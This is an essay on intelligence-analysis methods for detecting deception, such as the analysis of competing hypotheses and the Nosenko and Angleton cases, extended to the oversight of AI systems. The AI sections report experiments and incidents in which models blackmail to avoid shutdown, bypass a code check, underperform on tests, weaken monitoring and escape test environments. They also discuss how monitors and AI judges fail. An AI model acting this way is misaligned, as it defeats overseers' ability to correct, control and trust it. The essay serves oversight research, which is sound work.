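Heuer later turned his advice about rival explanations into a procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes it as a "surprisingly effective, proven" procedure with eight steps. It became a standard part of analysts' training in the United States and Britain.

The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. For each row, the analyst marks whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation, and sets aside evidence that fits them all. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely. The analyst then checks how much this conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong or deceptive, reports how likely each explanation is, and lists future events that would suggest a different answer.

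Here is how part of the Nosenko case might look.

| Evidence | Genuine and truthful | Genuine, but exaggerating | Sent by the KGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lied about his rank | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| He had never heard of a great Soviet deception | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| He supplied information on about 2,000 KGB officers | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
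| The KGB recalled officers because of his defection | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The KGB put him on a list of traitors to assassinate | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The table shows why the list of explanations matters. An analyst who considered only a truthful defector and a KGB plant would treat Nosenko's lie about his rank as evidence that he was a plant. Once the analyst also considers the explanation in the middle column, the lie is only weak evidence about whether the KGB sent him. The evidence in the second row fits every explanation, so it should not affect the analyst's judgment.

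But someone determined to believe that Nosenko was a plant could mark every item in the last column "Consistent" by saying that the KGB was willing to make a large sacrifice, staged the recalls and planted the list. There would then be no evidence against that hypothesis, and ACH would rank it as highly as the one in the middle column. A method that looks only for inconsistencies may therefore favour deception as an explanation.

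Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist who worked with Heuer, took a different approach in the report by Daniel and colleagues. He thought major deceptions were too unusual for statistics to help much. He wanted people with a gift for understanding others to judge whether the evidence formed a logical and credible plot. Such people might well notice a plan that a table would not reveal. But skilled deceivers try to supply a coherent plot, and Angleton's theory was also very coherent.

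### How likely would the evidence be otherwise?

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, worried that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) could make analysts easier to deceive. It encourages them to ask how likely an explanation is given the evidence, but does not make them ask how often the same evidence would appear if the explanation were false.

In their hypothetical example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a country and takes it as a sign of a nuclear weapons programme. But companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose one in ten such countries has a weapons programme, and analysts would detect krypton in 90% of those. If they would detect it in only 2% of the others, finding krypton raises the chance of a programme from 10% to 83%. If pipelines are common and analysts would detect krypton in 40% of the others, the chance rises to only 20%. A government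 could even release the gas as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours.

Their version, called ACH-CD, requires analysts to include deception among the explanations and to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be both if an explanation were true and if it were false. Software then ranks the evidence by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The ranking shows analysts which signs the enemy would have to hide, which it might want to fake and which have no value either way. The software also adds an explanation called "Other", in case the analysts have missed the right one.

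Estimating these likelihoods makes it harder to explain everything as deception. Someone who believed Nosenko was a plant could still say that the KGB staged the recalls after he defected, but would have to say how likely that was. Suppose this person was 80% sure at first, and thought the KGB would recall its officers 50% of the time after a real defection and 5% of the time after sending a plant. Learning of the recalls should then lower their confidence that Nosenko was a plant from 80% to 29%.

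The results are still only as good as the estimates. Someone who thought the KGB was equally likely to recall officers in both cases would learn nothing from the recalls. Stech and Elsässer demonstrated their method by applying it to Japan's planning before the 1942 Battle of Midway, where American aircraft carriers surprised the Japanese fleet and sank four of its carriers. This doesn't test the method, because people who know how a battle ended can easily see which evidence mattered.

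### Checklists for deception

Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, devised four checklists for deciding whether to suspect deception. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* lists them by the acronyms analysts learn.

| Checklist | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | What would the adversary gain? Can it get false information to us, and see whether we believe it? |
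| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has the adversary deceived people in this way before? |
| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could the adversary control or mislead this source? How does the source know? |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Do independent sources agree? Is anything missing that we would expect to see? |

The first two checklists would have produced much the same answers for every Soviet source in the 1960s, because the KGB always had a motive and a long history of deception. Those answers might reasonably make an analyst more suspicious in general, but only the questions about the particular source and its evidence could help anyone tell a genuine source from a plant.

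The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) tells American military analysts to judge a source separately from its information, because an excellent source may pass on a third-hand rumour and a source with a poor record may occasionally have something critical. Analysts should finish judging the information before they consider where it came from, and write down their doubts so they don't forget them.

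This advice would have helped the CIA separate Golitsyn's lead about Sasha, which came from inside the KGB, from the accusations he had only inferred.

The primer also recommends considering deception as part of every check, because analysts who leave it for a separate review understand the evidence less well. This is in tension with Heuer's idea of a separate staff. Both recommendations could be followed if ordinary analysts did the routine checks and passed only the largest questions to the staff.

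### Incongruities and uncontrolled channels

A deceiver has to hide something real and show something false, and will rarely do either perfectly. Whaley and Jeffrey Busby argued in 2002 that every deception therefore leaves incongruities for someone to find. This is a useful reason to keep looking, but honest people and ordinary accidents also produce incongruities, so finding one doesn't show that anyone is being deceptive.

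According to Stech and Elsässer, R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence against German air power during the Second World War, advised analysts to tell the difference by examining an anomaly through several kinds of intelligence and at different levels of detail. He also advised them to look at how much the data varied as well as the average. For example, a real army headquarters might send 100 radio messages on an average day, but 60 on a quiet day and 150 on a busy one. A fake headquarters working from a script might match the average but give itself away by sending between 95 and 105 every day, which is too regular.

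Jones also recommended experiments that make the enemy reveal something. In a famous example before the Battle of Midway, the Americans suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the island report in an unencrypted radio message that it was short of fresh water. They soon decoded a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

Checking several sources can also help separate deception from ordinary error. Stech and Elsässer distinguish local problems, such as a broken sensor or an informant who lies for money, from deception that the enemy coordinates across many sources. Local problems are unlikely to form a consistent pattern. If three independent sources each have a 10% chance of wrongly pointing to an attack in the north, all three will do so by accident only one time in 1,000. If all three turn out to be wrong in the same way, deception becomes a much better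 explanation.

The most useful sources are uncontrolled channels, which the suspected deceiver cannot shape. An analyst lists the channels through which information arrives and works out which ones the suspect could influence. The analyst then predicts what the remaining channels would show if the suspect were honest and if the suspect were lying, and checks. Ames's investigators did something like this when they looked at his bank records.

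Heuer wrote that deceivers try to control as many information channels as possible, because people are more confident in a few reports that agree than in a larger number that partly conflict. A consistent picture should therefore reassure an analyst less if it comes from only a few sources, especially if one adversary could influence them all.

An uncontrolled channel isn't enough, however. The targets in Whaley's 68 cases all had some warning, and Heuer concluded that analysts can't count on interpreting even a lucky leak correctly, because people explain away what they don't expect. This is a good reason to write down, before looking, what result would change one's mind.

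In their 2007 book on counterdeception, Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz describe detection as only one part of a longer process. A target has to be aware that deception is possible, detect it and work out what the deceiver is really doing. The target can then block the deception, expose it or quietly exploit it, as the British did when they turned German agents against Germany. Exposing a deception stops it, but the deceiver then learns which trick has failed.

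### Do these methods work?

Researchers have tested ACH more than any of the other methods, and the results are mostly disappointing. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) studied 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and then used it, while the others used whatever method they liked.

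The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 pieces of evidence about him, such as the language he spoke. They also knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each trait was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a 46% chance.

| What the analysts did | Used ACH | Used any method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
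| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Took account of the size of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but hardly more likely to be right. One reason may be that it has no step for base rates. The evidence alone fitted the Acanda tribe about as well as it fitted the Conda, but the Acanda were only 5% of the population, which made them the least likely of the four tribes. The same omission would matter a great deal in a search for deception, where the base rate is often very low.

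The analysts also didn't follow ACH closely. They were supposed to judge explanations only by the evidence against them, but 19 of the 25 who used the method also counted the evidence in favour. More training might have helped, although half a day may be all that many working analysts get.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examines the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Analysts who used ACH were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less likely to add up to 100% when they should have. Statistically correcting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up, then averaging them across analysts, worked much better, reducing the error by 61%.

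Dhami and colleagues describe earlier tests that were even smaller. In a 2008 study of 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no experience of analysis. The experienced analysts had less of this bias to begin with. Another study had nine groups of three students, all of whom used ACH, so it couldn't show whether the method helped. In tests with 27 junior engineers, those who used ACH did not consistently do better than those who used other techniques.

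More recent experiments have also failed to show that ACH helps. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario, or stop the order in which people received evidence from affecting their conclusions. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. They found that ACH did not make people's probabilities more coherent. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that the layout of the ACH table did not reduce confirmation bias either, though most of the professional analysts they tested didn't show this bias in the first place.

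These experiments are good evidence that ACH does not generally improve people's judgement of probabilities, but much weaker evidence about deception. In the tribes experiment, for example, the captured man had taken a truth serum, and the instructions said his information was accurate. Nobody was trying to mislead the analysts, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH would help them consider the possibility of deception.

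A 2001 study by Paul Johnson and colleagues comes closer to the real problem. They asked 24 auditors, all partners in international accounting firms, to review the accounts of four real companies. The auditors didn't know that all four had committed fraud. Many missed it, but a few consistently found it. Fraud is so rare that auditors get little practice at finding it. Johnson and colleagues thought that the successful auditors interpreted inconsistencies in the accounts by asking what the managers wanted to achieve and how they might have gone about it. The researchers wrote a computer program that reasoned this way, and it could detect the frauds too.

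This supports the advice to connect anomalies with an adversary's goals, but so few auditors succeeded that it is hard to be sure what made them better. All four companies were also fraudulent, so an auditor who distrusted every company would have had a perfect score, and the results don't show how often the successful auditors would have suspected an honest company.

There is even less evidence for the rest of the advice. At a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, speakers discussed several behavioural science techniques that intelligence agencies had used or considered. None had been carefully evaluated in the field. Heuer called his own proposals suggestive, not prescriptive. The case for uncontrolled channels is stronger than the case for ACH, because it rests partly on simple logic and partly on how people discover lies. But that doesn't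 establish how well an analyst who looks for such a channel will do.

### What the CIA's experience suggests about organisations

Better reasoning might not have prevented the CIA's search for moles, because officers such as McCoy reasoned well but their superiors overruled them. Royden drew four lessons from the affair, most of them about who has power over whom.

The main lesson is that no counterintelligence officer should have unlimited authority. Angleton had modelled his staff on Britain's wartime Double Cross system, whose officers could effectively veto other intelligence operations. His staff could read all the files of the CIA's Soviet division, but the division knew nothing about the staff's work. People outside the staff therefore had little chance to find its mistakes. Royden still considered counterintelligence vital, but thought it should be only one voice in decisions about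 operations.

He also recommended mixing permanent staff with people who rotate in from other parts of the agency for a few years. Long experience is valuable for the daily work, but senior posts need someone new from time to time. Angleton held his post for 20 years. Rotation also has a drawback, because the search for a spy can take many years and newcomers may not recognise an old pattern.

Royden's third lesson is that an organisation should never show a defector its files, except for the information he supplied himself. Once Golitsyn had read the CIA's files, nobody could tell what he had known from what he had guessed. An agency that followed this rule might occasionally lose a lead, since a defector may recognise a name or an operation when he sees it. It could recover some of these leads by showing him suspects' names mixed with those of people it knew to be innocent, as the police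 do in an identity parade.

Finally, Royden warned against reaching firm judgements by reasoning without hard facts. He compared Angleton's case for moles with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had an active programme for weapons of mass destruction. An agency can heed this warning and still follow Heuer's advice, quoted by McPherson, that analysts should not reject the possibility of deception "until it is disproved" or until they have searched for it systematically and found nothing. It can keep a possibility open for years without acting as if it were true. The CIA, for example, could have gone on checking Nosenko's information while he lived freely.

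Royden drew all four lessons from a single affair, with hindsight. The "Angleton syndrome" that later hampered the search for Ames is a warning against applying them too eagerly.

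## Which of these lessons fit the oversight of AI systems?

Intelligence agencies learned these lessons by judging people, who have careers, debts and fears. An AI system has none of these, but an organisation that relies on one still has to decide how far to trust it without fully seeing how it works. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, argues that judging people and judging AI systems are similar enough for counterintelligence to cover both.

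### AI as a trusted insider

Graves begins with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail.

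Graves is more worried about an AI system that helps decide what an intelligence agency believes than about one that blackmails people, which Graves doesn't expect to happen. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI "co-workers" that help draft its key judgments. Such a system would summarise some reports and leave others out before an analyst had read anything. It could distort an agency's view of the world, as Philby did, and wouldn't need to steal documents to do so.

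According to Graves, AI is a counterintelligence problem only when a system has trusted access, some freedom to decide, and influence over what the institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. A model that simply gets facts wrong is an accuracy problem, and one that an outsider has hacked is a security problem.

Graves wants agencies to employ officers who track which data each AI system has used and which reports it helped to write. If a system turned out to be unreliable, the agency would have to review every judgement it had influenced. The developer could fix the model but couldn't recall the intelligence estimates it had already affected. This is good advice whether or not any AI system tries to deceive its overseers, because one that makes careless mistakes could distort the same reports.

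The comparison is weaker on motive. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) lists money, ideology, compromise and ego as the classic reasons people spy. Graves accepts that AI systems don't betray anyone for these reasons. But investigators also use motives to decide where to look. They examined Ames's finances because spies often get paid, and there is no equivalent place to look for an AI system's reward.

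Graves's historical cases are also one-sided. In each of them (Hanssen, Ames, Philby and the surprise attack of 1973), an agency was too trusting or too sure of itself. Graves doesn't discuss Angleton's search for moles, which is the best evidence of what can happen when counterintelligence officers go looking for disloyalty. A reader who knew only the article's cases would underestimate the proposal's downsides, although Graves expects most anomalies to be innocent.

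The blackmail experiment is harder to interpret than Graves suggests. The article says that researchers engineered the scenario but not the response. But Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. Small changes to the instructions also matter a great deal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating alarming AI behaviour, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.1 by Hopman and colleagues. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when they removed a line telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

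*Thought Branches* (2025) tested whether self-preservation explained the blackmail by rerunning four models' reasoning many times with particular sentences replaced. The models sometimes wrote about wanting to survive, but those sentences had almost no effect on whether they went on to blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. The models' written reasoning therefore gave a poor account of what drove them, even though researchers could read it directly.

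### What an overseer of AI can do that the CIA could not

An overseer can often restart an AI system from the moment before it did something strange, with no memory of what followed, and see whether it does the same thing again. *Thought Branches* used this method, which no intelligence agency could use on a defector. By the time the CIA questioned Nosenko again in 1967 and 1968, he had been through years of accusations and had learned what he ought to say.

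| | Human source or insider | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to deceive | Familiar, such as money or ideology | Often unclear, and there may be no plan |
| Repeating the event | Impossible | Often possible if someone kept the records |
| Looking inside | Impossible | Partly possible |
| Second opinions | From people with varied backgrounds | Often from models that make similar mistakes |
| The judge's threshold | Hard to measure or change | Easy to change, and measurable with good test cases |
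| Knowledge of how overseers work | From training, leaks or experience | Possibly from published research |

The paper *Model Incrimination* shows how an investigation of this kind can work. It describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, was given a simple coding task. To finish, the model had to save its changes, but a checking program blocked this because the existing code was full of errors. The model could fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check, which it did 13% of the time. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work it would take to fix the errors.

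The researchers tested whether the model was lazy by working out how a lazy model would behave. It should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and this model did. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

They then looked for signs that the model knew it was doing wrong by letting it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. A model with something to hide should prefer a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, but Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. The researchers concluded that the model really was disposed to avoid effort, and that they had no substantial evidence of anything worse. They said they could easily be wrong, because the model might have recognised the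 test or found the choice confusing.

Overseers can also test their methods on cases where they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked directly. An auditor who claims to be able to find hidden loyalties can try to find them in these models. The CIA had no set of defectors with known loyalties on whom to test Angleton's methods. Success with these models would still be only partial evidence that a method works, because implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

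Developers can also measure how much a verdict depends on the judge. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) had different AI judges score the same set of language model answers for signs of bad values. The share of answers that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge they used and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. Nobody could test how a slightly more trusting Angleton would have handled the Nosenko case, but a developer can rerun a monitor with a slightly different threshold in an afternoon.

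Rerunning an agent is harder. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that investigators need the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even those may not be enough if the agent used a live website that has since changed. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic chose the main cases in one of its audits from transcripts where the model didn't mention being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler kinds of awareness.

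### Ten monitors and 3.5 opinions

An overseer who doubts one monitor's verdict can ask nine more, but this helps much less than it seems to, because monitors often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this overlap among ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that level, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

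A standard formula gives the same figure. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, that is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 4.6, and adding more would never raise that to five.

Choosing better judges may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to share errors when they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same underlying design. Developers often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor may share the agent's errors and approve mistakes it should catch.

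Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a separate kind of AI judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study did not establish whether this came from similar training, overly literal reading or some other cause. The human graders disagreed on some items, so a few of the "errors" may not have been errors.

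Overseers often look for contradictions to find where their monitors are wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this fails when models consistently make the same error, because there is no contradiction to find. The study found that the models' internal activity can sometimes reveal the shared error when their answers can't.

Human analysts share errors too, as the believers in the Master Plan did. But the CIA also employed Leonard McCoy, who read the same files and reached the opposite conclusion. If an AI monitor believed Nosenko was a plant, ten copies of it would probably all believe the same.

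If one copy of a model has a harmful tendency, every copy probably has it too and will show it in similar circumstances. Hanssen's treachery, by contrast, was not evidence against other FBI officers. Shared tendencies make a real problem much more serious, but they also let an overseer learn about every copy by carefully investigating one.

### A subject that may know the literature

Philby knew how MI6 caught spies because catching them was his job. A language model might know how its overseers work because its training text can include research on monitoring and histories of espionage. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI think it is reasonable to expect that models could copy the many human schemes described in their training data. Overseers should therefore not rely on methods that stop working once they are published.

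This knowledge also makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. Frontier models have learned from decades of fiction about computers that resist being switched off. Graves reports that Anthropic has offered this as an explanation of the blackmail, and argues that it makes the problem worse, since nobody knows what other stories a model might act out. That is a fair point about the danger, because a threat that follows a familiar plot can do as much harm as a planned one, but it is less help to an investigator. If a captured officer's notebook contained a detailed scheme for fooling his interrogators, they would treat it as strong evidence that he meant to deceive them. A similar scheme written by a model is weaker evidence of intent, because the model may be continuing the kind of story it seems to be in.

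### Strange behaviour without a plan

Human liars usually have some reason for lying, even if it is only vanity. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which an AI system did something alarming and investigators found a more innocent explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made up search results when the real ones contained damaging claims about Anthropic. The model had taken the claims for planted text meant to hijack it, which it was trained to ignore, but its behavior looked like a cover-up. In another case, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would have consequences for its deployment, often because it interpreted the warning as an instruction to do badly.

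The essay's cases were chosen to make this point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is innocent. But they show that the innocent explanation may be one nobody would think of when judging a person.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herb Terrace, who was raising a chimpanzee called Nim, systematically reviewed his recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange. The earlier researchers had collected impressive moments without asking how often they would occur by chance.

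Some AI experiments have the same weakness. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down will sometimes follow one order and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless version, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive. They want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

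According to ABC News, the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 had treated routine coding instructions as permission to do so. This is compatible with a misunderstanding, excessive eagerness to finish the job, or a tendency to avoid being watched. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to look for the reason by testing models in paired situations, rerunning the agents many times from the same point, and examining their internal activity. All three are ways to get new evidence, which the company needs more than further interpretation of the evidence it already has.

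### The two missing tests

Suppose an agent reports that all of a program's tests passed, but a log shows that two of them never ran. The agent may have been trying to deceive its user, or it may have lost track of what it had done. Suppose also that an agent that is deceiving its user is three times as likely to make a false report like this as one that isn't.

An overseer who knows from past investigations that about 2% of agents in this position turn out to be deceptive should raise that estimate to about 6% after reading the log. Another overseer, who starts at 50% because they have heard so many warnings about deceptive AI, should move to 75% after reading the same log. Both have reasoned correctly, and the evidence was equally weak for both. The suspicious overseer will probably feel that they have caught the agent in a lie, but 48 of the 69 points now separating the two estimates were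 there before either overseer read the log.

Both overseers can now seek better evidence by restarting the agent many times from just before it wrote its report and telling it in half of these runs that someone will check the log. An agent that was hiding the gap should admit to it more often when it expects a check, while an agent that had lost track should make the same mistake either way. Suppose they would see this difference 60% of the time if the agent was deceptive and 3% of the time if it wasn't, making it 20 times as likely under deception.

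| | Overseer who starts at 2% | Overseer who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the log | 6% | 75% |
| If the reruns show the difference | 55% | 98% |
| If the reruns don't show it | 2.5% | 55% |

The first overseer reaches 55% after a result that points strongly to deception, and the suspicious overseer ends up at 55% after a result that points towards innocence, so they would be equally worried about agents with opposite test results.

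This doesn't prove that 2% is the right starting estimate. If half of all such cases had turned out to be deceptive, 50% would be right. But the estimate should come from investigated cases rather than from a general warning about AI.

The figure of 20 also depends on a well-designed test. Telling an agent that someone will check its work might make a careless agent more careful as well as a deceptive one more honest. To distinguish the two, the overseers could add runs in which they only remind the agent to be accurate. If the reminder works as well as the threat of a check, carelessness is the better explanation.

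Neither overseer needs to settle any of this before running the two missing tests, but the agent's motive matters for what they do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a simple automatic block may be enough to stop a confused agent from repeating a mistake, but an agent that meant to evade its overseers would look for a way around the block too.

### Practices for overseers, and what they cost

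Overseers should measure how often a monitor flags systems they know to be honest. Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on two of the deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built. They gave the probes false statements that were not meant to fool anyone, such as sarcasm, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", the beliefs of a medieval peasant, and a deceptive line that the model was only translating. The probes often classified these as deceptive. A monitor that makes this mistake in a test will probably also make it in deployment.

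Controls are just as useful for judging a model's general character. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art, which should have been harmless, and a judge rated 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Without that comparison, a similar figure for another model might look alarming.

Honest cases are hard to collect, however. Smith and colleagues argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. Measuring a low error rate also takes many examples. To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one honest system in 1,000, an overseer would need to test it on about 3,000 honest cases and see no alarms. A smaller set is still useful, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a few trusted examples to identify the mistakes that a group of AI judges shares.

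An overseer also needs an uncontrolled channel. In the example this was the log, which the agent couldn't change because the machine that ran the tests wrote it. Graves hopes that readings of a model's internal activity will provide another such channel, because an institution that relies only on what a model says may mistake feigned compliance for real compliance. Those readings are still unreliable, so plain records of what happened are the safer choice where they exist. Someone has to set up these records before anything goes wrong, pay to store them and keep the agent from editing them. Denying an agent access also makes it less useful, since it can't repair a logging system it isn't allowed to change.

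Before an investigation starts, the investigators should write down what result would clear the system. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers who propose an explanation of a model's behaviour to say what evidence would prove it wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* likewise describes a neutral investigation that aims either to exonerate the model or to build a compelling case against it.

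The same essay gives advice that could undermine this. It suggests that when a prediction fails, investigators should usually suspect a badly designed experiment and change their minds very little. That is often sensible, because there are many reasons a model might not conceal what it did. But an investigator who applied this advice to every failed test could never clear any model, much as nothing could clear Nosenko. The essay mentions positive controls as a solution. If the same test has already exposed a model known to be deceptive, its failure to expose this one is some evidence that this one isn't. The drawback of committing to a standard in advance is that a deceptive system will occasionally meet it. An overseer can reopen the case if new evidence turns up, but shouldn't do so merely because the result was disappointing.

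Some checks should be random, for the same reason the defender in the two-site game did well to toss a coin. A system can't prepare for a check that nobody has planned. Random checks also show what the monitors are missing, which a review of flagged transcripts can't do. If reviewers read a random 1% of transcripts, they will almost certainly miss a single act of deception. But if a model deceives in 300 transcripts, they have a 95% chance of reading at least one of them.

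Most of the work that overseers read will be innocent, and reading it is expensive. Mulligan describes a similar difficulty for security services trying to catch spies who leave packages for each other. Many people drop paper cups in the street, and a spy occasionally drops one to pass on a message. A security service can't investigate every cup, but it can investigate every cup dropped by a suspected intelligence officer. An overseer of AI can't narrow the search in quite this way when all the agents are copies of one model. But the overseer can check more often when an agent could do more damage, such as when the agent has access to security systems, and still sample some of everything else.

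Whoever raises an accusation should not also decide whether it is true. Interrogators who expect guilt can make innocent people sound defensive, and something similar can happen with AI judges. Gupta and colleagues found that many studies used leading phrases in their instructions to judges, such as "I am worried it might be harmful". A judge should see the evidence without the accuser's opinion of it. Separating the roles in this way takes longer, and the judge may lose useful context. The separation achieves little if the accuser and the judge are copies of the same model, so the most serious cases need a person, or at least a very different system, as the judge.

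Finally, an AI system should never gain authority for accusing others. Golitsyn gained access to the CIA's files this way, which gave him more people to accuse. A developer could make the same mistake by giving more trust or wider access to whichever monitor reported the most suspicious behaviour, or by rewarding accusations during training without checking whether they were right.

Aditya and Gerson, in *why did my model do that*, show how much an AI's decision to report wrongdoing can depend on things other than the wrongdoing. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and the model sometimes added a warning about this to the email. When the researchers changed the recipient but kept the facts the same, the rate of warnings ranged from 88% for the company's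 board to 11% for landlords. The rate for regulators was only 23%.

In that experiment, the accusations were true, but a regulator who received none would have been wrong to feel reassured. The model's explanations were not much help either, because it gave many reasons at once, and the one it gave most often was not the one that had the most effect. An overseer should treat an AI's accusation as a lead to check, as the CIA should have done with Golitsyn's, and should not treat the absence of one as evidence that nothing is wrong. Checking every lead takes time, which delays the response to true accusations.

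### Could restraint become an excuse?

An overseer who demands good evidence before accusing an AI system of deception may end up doing nothing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. One of its own monitoring tools had sent an alert in late June, and cautioning the people who received it about false alarms would not have helped them.

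The problem also seems to be growing. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for screenshots and links showing conversations with AI systems. In more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, they identified 698 incidents related to scheming. The monthly number of incidents rose nearly fivefold, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. The search looked for posts about misbehaviour, so these figures aren't a base rate, and the 698 incidents include some in which an AI system disobeyed openly. But increased discussion is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

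Gupta and colleagues take this objection seriously, acknowledging that calls for more evidence helped delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They respond by asking for different evidence for different purposes. Alarming behaviour alone can justify closer monitoring and an investigation. Evidence that the behaviour reliably causes harm strengthens the case for restricting the model. Only a claim about why the model behaved that way requires experiments that separate the possible causes. An overseer can therefore act early without claiming that the model meant to deceive.

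Overclaiming is also dangerous for people who worry about AI. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a history of sensational stories will make a true case harder to believe. The CIA had a similar problem when embarrassment over Angleton slowed its search for Ames.

The objection also assumes that an overseer can avoid false accusations only by raising the threshold for concern. Suppose a company finds 1,000 false reports like the one about the missing tests, and 60 of them are deceptive. An overseer who accuses every agent will be wrong 940 times, and one who ignores every report will miss all 60 deceptions. A third overseer investigates all 1,000 with the reruns described earlier, and would accuse about 36 of the deceptive agents and 28 of the others. This overseer takes every report as seriously as the first does, but more than half of the accusations would be correct.

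That still leaves 24 deceptive agents that the reruns didn't expose, and reruns cost money. Some precautions don't require anyone to identify which agents are deceptive. OpenAI advises its customers to keep human approval for consequential actions because its monitoring can miss things. An approval step slows down honest and deceptive agents alike.
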